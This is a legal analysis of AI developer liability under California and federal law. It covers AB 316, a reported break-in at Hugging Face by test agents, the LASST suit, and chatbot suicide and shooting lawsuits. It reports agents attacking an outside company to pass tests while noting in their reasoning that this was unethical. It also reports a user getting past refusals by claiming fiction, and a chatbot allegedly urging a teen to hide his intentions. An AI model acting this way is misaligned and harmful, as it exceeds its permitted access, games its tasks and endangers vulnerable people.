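California Civil Code section 1714.46, commonly called AB 316 after the bill that created it, has barred this defense since January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

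If I carelessly leave a tool outside and a burglar uses it to break into your house, a court may decide that the burglar's choice breaks the link between my carelessness and your loss. A developer could have argued that an agent's "choice" to attack Hugging Face broke the link in the same way. AB 316 bars that argument. Many courts would probably have rejected it anyway, since software is not a legal person, but plaintiffs in California no longer have to spend time and money rebutting it.

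Under AB 316, a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong to hold a developer liable. The statute expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could argue each of these points if Hugging Face sued it for negligence.

*Causation.* Suppose Hugging Face claimed that OpenAI should have stopped the test on June 27. OpenAI could answer that the July attack came from later runs, which used a flaw nobody had discovered by June 27, so stopping the June run would have changed nothing. This answer would be weaker against a claim about July 7, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking the tests that OpenAI had just restarted.

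*Foreseeability.* OpenAI could argue that no reasonable company would have expected agents to get through several layers of security and attack an outside business to pass a test. As with the escaped worm, much depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. After the ExploitGym paper and the warnings of May and June, it was not hard to predict that agents would get online and go somewhere they should not, even if few could have named Hugging Face as the target. Later defendants will find this argument harder to make. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), thinks that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen."

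OpenAI could blame the maker of the software that the agents exploited, the users who left their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face itself for flaws in its systems. A jury might assign some of the fault to each. In a case about the Claude incidents, Anthropic could blame Irregular.

Developers are most likely to revive the forbidden defense by arguing that they could not have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument can rest on the same evidence as the claim that the agent acted on its own. The statute allows the first and bars the second, so judges will have to tell them apart. One sensible approach would be to let a developer describe how the agent behaved, but require it to show what it did beforehand to find out whether an agent might behave that way. A developer that had run few tests could not then use its ignorance as a defense.

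### The LASST suit

Hugging Face has not sued, and its chief executive said at the end of July that it would not take legal action for the time being. The first plaintiff was Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, which sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims.

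LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another law, and LASST uses the state's anti-hacking statute, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data from Hugging Face's systems without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" into them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

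Under the "unfair" part, LASST argues that OpenAI makes unsafe decisions and leaves the rest of the world to bear the consequences. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions OpenAI's decisions to switch off its cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

In its suit, LASST asks for an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It also asks the court to stop the alleged unfair practices and make OpenAI pay LASST's legal fees, but it does not seek damages. OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

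The complaint uses AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, rather than OpenAI, did the hacking. One difficulty is that AB 316 concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is LASST, not Hugging Face. Another is whether a nonprofit may sue over the injury LASST claims, which is that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the incident instead of doing other work.

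The word "knowingly" is the larger difficulty for LASST, which still has to show that OpenAI knew. AB 316 does not help with this. OpenAI can deny knowledge without mentioning autonomy, by pointing out that its staff did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the intrusion.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it, like a courier who suspects that a package contains drugs and chooses not to look. The warnings give this claim some support. LASST can also cite METR's finding that some agents wrote in their reasoning that their own conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and OpenAI could have monitored that reasoning more closely. But staff investigated the alerts in June and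 July, and in July they closed the routes they had found. On the public record, OpenAI's conduct looks more like negligence than a violation of the statute that LASST chose, although evidence from internal messages could change that.

The injunction has a similar weakness. If OpenAI did not know in July that its agents were inside Hugging Face, an order against "knowingly" causing such access would not have prevented the attack. The order could still matter next time, because it would give the company a strong reason to stop a test at the first alarm. The request to stop unfair practices might do more, since it covers how OpenAI runs its tests as well as their results.

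### Federal hacking law and the missing intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, and anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may be able to sue. The agents did most of what the act describes, but it is unclear whose intent counts. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

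Judging by their messages, the agents seem to have been trying to get into Hugging Face, but software cannot be a defendant. A company can be charged, but it normally has criminal intent only through its employees, and nobody has produced evidence that an OpenAI employee intended the access. Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, concludes that there is "nobody to charge" and finds this absurd. Voss argues that if someone builds a bot, tells it to make as much money as possible, and it robs a bank, surely somebody has committed a crime.

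Cohen and colleagues think the act's recklessness provision may offer a way around the problem. They argue that a company could be reckless if it tells a powerful model to exploit security flaws, turns off the safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world. That plausibly describes the conduct, but the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. The provision therefore covers someone who deliberately logs into a hospital's computers and takes an obvious risk of crashing them. At least on the plain wording, it doesn't cover someone whose poorly contained program gets into those computers, which is much closer to what OpenAI did. Voss makes this objection, and it seems right.

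*United States v. Morris* (1991) does not remove the difficulty. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do damage. Cohen and colleagues point out that the program spread without further direction from Morris, which makes the case look like a good precedent for AI agents.

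The Morris case is a good precedent for the point that a defendant does not have to direct every step. Morris could not have escaped liability by arguing that his program chose its own targets. But he had written it to get into other people's computers, and the court held that he did not also have to intend the damage. OpenAI's position is different because it denies that it intended even the access.

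Other cases involving automated access have the same limit, because the company intended the access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had damaged a car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. In a more recent dispute that Voss describes, Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser agent that logged into shoppers' Amazon accounts for them. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026 on the grounds that a shopper's permission is not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold and heard arguments in June. Perplexity, too, had built its agent to visit Amazon's site.

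Some scholars would solve the problem by attributing the AI's apparent intent to the people behind it. *The Phantom Agent*, a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that Voss cites, argues that intent in law has always been partly a tool for assigning responsibility, not just a description of someone's thoughts. The proposal has a partial precedent. Federal courts already hold companies criminally liable for some crimes that employees commit on the job, even when the company had forbidden them. But in those cases a human had the guilty intent. Extending the rule to software would expand criminal liability considerably, and that seems a decision for Congress rather than for a judge interpreting a statute from the 1980s.

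In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order created no new offense, and Voss reads it as aimed at people who deliberately send agents to attack. Calo doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face incident would succeed. He told AFP that OpenAI would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Lawyers usually define recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a serious risk. The July 7 restart could meet that definition, but OpenAI might still not be guilty under the CFAA, because the act also requires intentional access.

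A private suit under the CFAA faces the same obstacle, because it requires a violation of the act. A company in Hugging Face's position would do better to sue for negligence, because it would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

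## When the developer says the user is to blame

No customer asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had no user to blame. In the lawsuits over chatbots, a user has usually harmed themselves or someone else after many conversations with the system. The developer can then reply that the user caused the harm, and perhaps broke the product's rules.

### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answered

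Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicide within months. The parents allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, offered to draft a suicide note and, a few hours before his death, commented on a photograph of his preparations. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, the chatbot allegedly urged him not to.

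Much of the complaint concerns decisions OpenAI made earlier. The parents say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The new instructions also prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". According to the complaint, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That timing fits the parents' theory, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any set of rules.

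OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, and listed unauthorized, unintended and improper use as well as "unforeseeable use". OpenAI also cited his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress. It separately invoked Section 230, a federal statute that has largely protected online platforms from suits over the content they carry.

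Insurance Journal (2025) describes the two main factual claims in OpenAI's answer: that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

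The two sides may disagree less about the referrals than they seem to. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the family's count that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* reports that, according to the suit, ChatGPT pointed him to the 988 crisis line in only 20% of these explicit exchanges. If each mention was a separate exchange, 20% would be about 255 referrals, which is consistent with "more than 100". The referrals are some evidence of care, but they also show that the system had detected the danger, and the conversations continued.

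In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases, including this one, which puts them before one judge without merging them (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). News outlets had reported no trial and no ruling on the misuse defense.

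### Did the chatbot cause the death?

To show actual cause under California law, the parents must prove that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death. It need not be the only factor, or even the main one. But the conduct is not a substantial factor if the same death would have happened without it.

OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier years therefore helps its defense only if it persuades a jury that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT. A victim's vulnerability does not weaken a claim by itself, because defendants are responsible for the harm they cause even to unusually vulnerable people. The parents can point out that their son had lived with suicidal thoughts for years and died after several months of intensive ChatGPT use. OpenAI can answer that information about suicide is easy to find elsewhere. The alleged advice to hide his intentions is harder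 to dismiss, because it may have deprived him of a chance of rescue. It also weakens the complaint that others failed to respond, at least to signs that the chatbot helped him conceal. However, OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored.

Legal cause is a separate difficulty because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped themselves, but is liable if its conduct caused a mental illness that made the impulse uncontrollable. Under the same decision, a defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable without proof of an uncontrollable impulse.

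This may be one reason the parents changed their case. Ostrovsky (2025), writing in TIME, reports that the amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could also increase the damages. But deciding to keep users talking is not the same as intending to distress them, and the parents would probably need internal documents to prove that intent.

OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A 24-year-old man killed himself after his church's pastors counseled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The Supreme Court of California held that the pastors had no such duty, because they were not therapists and he was not in their custody. A chatbot company might argue that it has even less of a duty than a pastor. But the Raines can fairly distinguish *Nally* on the facts they plead, because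 that case was about a failure to help and they allege that ChatGPT gave active assistance.

California also makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Some plaintiffs in the coordinated cases base negligence claims on this law, as Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* shows. The word "deliberately" raises the same problem of intent as the hacking cases, because no employee took part in the conversations.

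### Misuse that a company could expect

California's standard jury instructions excuse a manufacturer because of a user's misuse only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was the sole cause of the harm and was "so highly extraordinary" that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Kitchen chairs, for example, are not made for standing on, but chair makers know that people stand on them to change light bulbs.

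Only one item on OpenAI's list, "unforeseeable use", comes close to this test. A use can be unauthorized, unintended and improper and still be predictable. The list may not show what OpenAI will argue at trial, because defendants usually plead every defense they might want later.

On the facts in the complaint, it would be difficult to call Adam's use unforeseeable. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, so the company must have considered that people might do so. It had also written instructions for how the model should handle such conversations. According to Arshad, the family says OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages.

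OpenAI's argument that he got around the safeguards is better. His parents accept that he bypassed warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". Someone who deceives a system bears more responsibility for the result than someone who asks it directly. Still, pretending to write fiction is one of the best-known ways to get past a chatbot's refusals. The family also alleges that OpenAI told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. If so, OpenAI instructed the model to accept this kind of excuse.

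OpenAI acknowledged after the suit that some safeguards might fail in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). That statement came four months after Adam's death, so to use it well, his parents would have to show that the company already knew about this risk in April.

Even foreseeable misuse can reduce the damages, because a jury may assign part of the fault to the user. California compares a teenager's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age and experience, so Adam's share of the fault should be lower than an adult's. Some courts elsewhere refuse to reduce damages when the defendant's whole duty was to prevent self-harm, as when a psychiatric ward leaves a suicidal patient alone. OpenAI would deny having taken on a similar duty.

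### What terms of use can do

OpenAI's terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures. Users also agreed to use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. OpenAI can use these terms as evidence that Adam misused the product. The terms would help OpenAI much more if they worked as a waiver, because a valid waiver could defeat a claim outright.

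A waiver is unlikely to work against the Raines. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them instead. The parents' suit also includes a wrongful death claim for their own loss, and they never agreed to the terms in that capacity.

If their son had been an adult, the parents' own lack of consent would not have been enough to preserve their claim. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old drowned during a scuba class after signing a release. A California appeals court held that he had accepted the risk, and that this defeated his parents' claim too. Several of the coordinated cases concern adults, including men aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Their families cannot rely on the rule about minors.

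Plaintiffs can also answer that a clause about relying on ChatGPT for facts does not obviously warn anyone that the chatbot might encourage them to die, whereas a person who signs a scuba release knows that people drown while diving. Courts read such clauses narrowly. California also refuses to enforce waivers of gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing, and a manufacturer cannot use a waiver to escape strict liability for a consumer's injuries.

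The age rule may help OpenAI less than it appears to, because an unenforced rule is weak evidence of care. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. Courts usually don't allow later repairs as evidence, but in California strict product liability cases, the jury can hear about later improvements when it considers whether the earlier design was defective (*Ault v. International Harvester*, 1974).

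Terms of use do not waive a stranger's right to sue, because a user cannot give up that right for someone else by clicking a button.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

A shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025. A woman later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

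The claim about knowledge is mostly a factual one, and a judge deciding such a motion must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true. OpenAI can succeed on this point only if the complaint itself gives no good reason to think the company knew or should have known.

The argument about duty relies on an old rule that a person who sees danger coming generally has no legal obligation to warn anyone. California's supreme court restated the state's version in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), with exceptions for a defendant who has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim and for one who helped create the danger. Other states have similar exceptions.

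OpenAI's argument therefore addresses only part of the suit. The company can say it was a bystander if a user only told ChatGPT about a plan. But if ChatGPT encouraged the plan, the complaint is about what the product did and doesn't depend on a duty to warn.

OpenAI could still argue that the shooter's crime broke the chain of causation. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) shows when that argument fails. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station blamed the teenagers, but the Supreme Court of California held it liable because its contest made reckless driving likely.

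Similarly, if a developer was careless because its chatbot was likely to encourage violence, that violence does not excuse the developer. But the teenagers in *Weirum* had no reason to speed until the station gave them one, whereas someone planning a massacre may have decided on it before opening the app, so the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot made a real difference. *Weirum* also doesn't bind a court applying Florida law.

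### What did OpenAI know about Tumbler Ridge?

On February 10, 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, partly at a school. In April, families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities. They also allege that ChatGPT was dangerously defective.

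Later suits added an allegation, reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), that officials responsible for public relations overrode OpenAI's safety team, which had recommended referring the account to the authorities. The suits name Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, as one of those officials. OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions and has accused one of the plaintiffs' lawyers of making false claims.

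If the allegation is true, OpenAI can hardly claim that it did not know of the danger. If the staff reviewed the account and honestly concluded that it did not show a serious threat, the company has a much better defense. A jury would have to decide whether that conclusion was reasonable given what the staff had read, without relying on what happened months later. The internal messages should show which version is closer to the truth.

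In another case, OpenAI knew about a particular man whose former girlfriend alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot fueled his delusions about her. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begins with negligent entrustment, the rule that can make you liable for lending your car to a friend you know is drunk. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended while the court considered a longer order, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault, but if the company restored the account and he used it against her again, it could not claim that it had no warning.

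State governments have also sued. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state suits from October.

### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

The best-known exception to the bystander rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

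The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The therapist can meet it by giving a warning, or possibly by calling the police.

California has since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighborhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened any identifiable child, and it doubted that a general warning would have done much good. A statute now protects psychotherapists from liability unless a patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

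No established rule extends *Tarasoff* to chatbot companies. Plaintiffs can point out that people tell ChatGPT things they might otherwise tell only a therapist, and that OpenAI can read the messages, close the account and call the police. OpenAI can answer that it has never examined its users and has no professional training in predicting violence. *Nally* also helps OpenAI, because the court there would not treat even pastors who counseled suicidal people as therapists. The rule in *Thompson* may count against the Tumbler Ridge families if the shooter never identified a target, although police can do more about one named suspect than parents can about an unnamed danger. The court may first have to decide whether California or British Columbia law applies.

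The main policy objection is about privacy. Some people describe violent thoughts because they want help resisting them, and they may stop talking about them if they expect a visit from the police. The *Tarasoff* court considered this objection in the context of therapy and decided that public safety mattered more. But a chatbot company makes more mistakes because it has far more users than a therapist has patients.

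Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a killing. An automatic filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. That means it flags about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts is real. Employees could remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading thousands of private conversations.

This is a strong argument against requiring companies to report every alert. It is much weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, if the allegations are true, because trained staff had already read the messages and wanted to call the authorities. Federal privacy law allows communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A duty that applied only after a company's own reviewers had found a serious threat would require no new surveillance.

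However, a company could avoid that narrow duty by employing fewer reviewers. Courts could discourage this by asking what a reasonable company with the same resources would have noticed, but they would then have to decide how closely a reasonable company watches its users.

### Who pays when the attacker has no money?

Suppose a developer loses one of these cases under California law. The victim has $2 million in economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and $8 million in other losses, such as pain. The jury finds the attacker, who has no money, 70% at fault and the developer 30%.

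| | Total | Attacker's share (70%) | Developer's share (30%) | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic losses | $2 million | $1.4 million | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| Other losses | $8 million | $5.6 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million | $4.4 million |

California applies joint and several liability only to economic losses, so the developer pays the full $2 million of those plus 30% of the other $8 million, for a total of $4.4 million. It can seek repayment of $1.4 million from the attacker. If the attacker has no money, the developer recovers nothing and the victim never receives the remaining $5.6 million.

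Under this rule, even a developer that is certain to lose gains by blaming the attacker, because each percentage point of fault that the jury shifts to the attacker saves the developer $80,000. Juries often put most of the fault on whoever committed the violence. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's parking lot sued the bar over its poor security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim, and an appeals court let the bar use that division to limit what it paid.

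In some other states, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer would owe $3 million of the $10 million. Florida normally follows that rule. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart parking lot, its supreme court held that a negligent defendant cannot reduce its share by blaming someone who intentionally committed a crime. Florida's legislature has since changed this for property owners. If the *Merrill Crossings* rule still applies to a company like OpenAI, the developer could owe the full $10 million there.

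The user's fault matters more when the user is the victim than when someone else is. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal (2026) reports a state suit over her death and a federal suit over his. If California's rules applied to both, any fault a jury assigned to Soelberg would reduce every part of his estate's claim, but in the suit over his mother's death it would reduce only what OpenAI owed for noneconomic losses.

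### Models that anyone can modify

OpenAI could flag or close an account because ChatGPT runs on servers the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Users can also train the model further, and researchers have repeatedly shown that a little extra training can remove most of its refusals.

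A developer might release such a model with reasonable safeguards, and a hobbyist might then remove them and post the new version online under a false name. If a stranger used that version to plan an attack, the developer would have a better case for saying it had lost control of the model than OpenAI has in any of the cases above.

Courts have faced a similar problem with factory machines whose owners remove the safety guards. California's test for misuse also covers modifications, so the manufacturer has a defense only if the change was highly extraordinary. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model is quite ordinary. New York law is more favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable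 for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. A warning can help a worker who uses the machine, but it doesn't help someone harmed by an AI model that another person modified.

Even under California's rule, the plaintiff has to identify something the developer did wrong before it lost control. The obvious candidate is publishing the weights. A jury could ask whether the developer tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and whether it left dangerous material out of the training data. The jury would also have to consider the benefits of open models, which researchers can study and people can use without sending their private data to a company.

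Causation may be the hardest part. If several other models would have given the attacker the same help, the developer can say that its release changed nothing. Unlike the Raines, who have their son's transcripts, the victim may not even be able to prove which model the attacker used, because no company account holds a record of the conversations.

If the plaintiff gets past these obstacles, the jury can divide the fault among the developer, the hobbyist and the attacker. The developer's share might be small, but California would still make the developer pay all of the economic losses, and it may be the only one of the three that the victim can find and collect from. With the same $10 million in damages, a developer that was 5% at fault would owe $2.4 million.

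## When the developer says its system is not a product, or is protected speech

California's strict test for misuse is part of product liability law, so it helps a victim only if the developer supplied a product. OpenAI denies that it did. According to the National Law Review, the company describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in its filings in the coordinated California cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product.

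Because chatbots produce words, developers also have two defenses. They can argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the words as speech, or that the words are other people's content, for which Section 230 shields them from liability.

### What the label changes

In 1988 two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked relying on a book called *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The court also rejected the negligence claim because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. It accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and suggested in passing that software that fails to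 work as designed might also be a product.

Suppose Anna photographs a mushroom, a chatbot tells her it is edible, and she eats it and needs a liver transplant. If the chatbot is a product, she may not have to prove that its developer was careless. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), she can win in California by showing that the design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also win if she shows that the design caused her injury and the developer fails to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Proving that could be difficult for a developer that cannot explain why its model got the mushroom wrong.

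If the chatbot is a service, Anna has to prove that the company was careless. If a court treats the answer as an idea, like the text of the encyclopedia, she may lose even if the company was careless.

The National Law Review article calls the service argument "dispositive" if a court accepts it. That would defeat the product claims, but a plaintiff could still sue for negligence.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

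Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI and had allegedly fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants replied that the app was a service, relying on what the lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) call the prevailing view that software is not a product.

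On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and cited failed suits over a stabbing blamed on a video game and a suicide blamed on Dungeons & Dragons. But she also cited *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court allowed that product claim because it concerned how the app worked, not any idea the app conveyed.

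Conway applied this distinction to Garcia's complaint. Garcia objected to some of what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

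Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. The National Law Review article treats it as a finding that the chatbot was a product, while an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, republished by Mondaq, calls the question open. The judge let claims about design proceed as product claims, but she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts are free to disagree with her.

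In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction between the app and its ideas "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He would hold that intangible things are never products.

Goldman is right that some allegations fall on both sides of the line, but others do not. A useful test is whether the company could fix the alleged defect without changing what its characters may say. It could add an age check or alert a parent after five hours of use without censoring any topic, but stopping a character from romanticizing death would mean changing the content. Human mannerisms are a hard case because a character's way of talking is both a design choice and much of what the character expresses.

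Goldman also argued that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring one online. A month after the *Garcia* ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, 2025). That decision concerns sexual material harmful to minors and may not extend to ordinary chatbots, but Goldman's claim no longer holds for every online age check.

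Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly helped to build its technology into the app. Under the ruling, a supplier is liable only if its component was itself defective, or if it took a substantial part in the integration that made the finished product defective. Selling standard access to a model might not be enough to make a supplier liable. Goldman fears that the ruling could make any model supplier strictly liable for what its customers build, but it is narrower than that.

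No appeals court reviewed any of this. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The following January, the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits.

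Some rulings in the ChatGPT cases have been about procedure. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause or dismiss a suit just because a similar one was pending in state court. Congress could decide for the whole country whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make them products under federal law.

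### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. It compared Garcia's claims to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games" (quoted in the George Mason slides). In one such suit, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their son shot himself while listening to Osbourne's music. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the claim.

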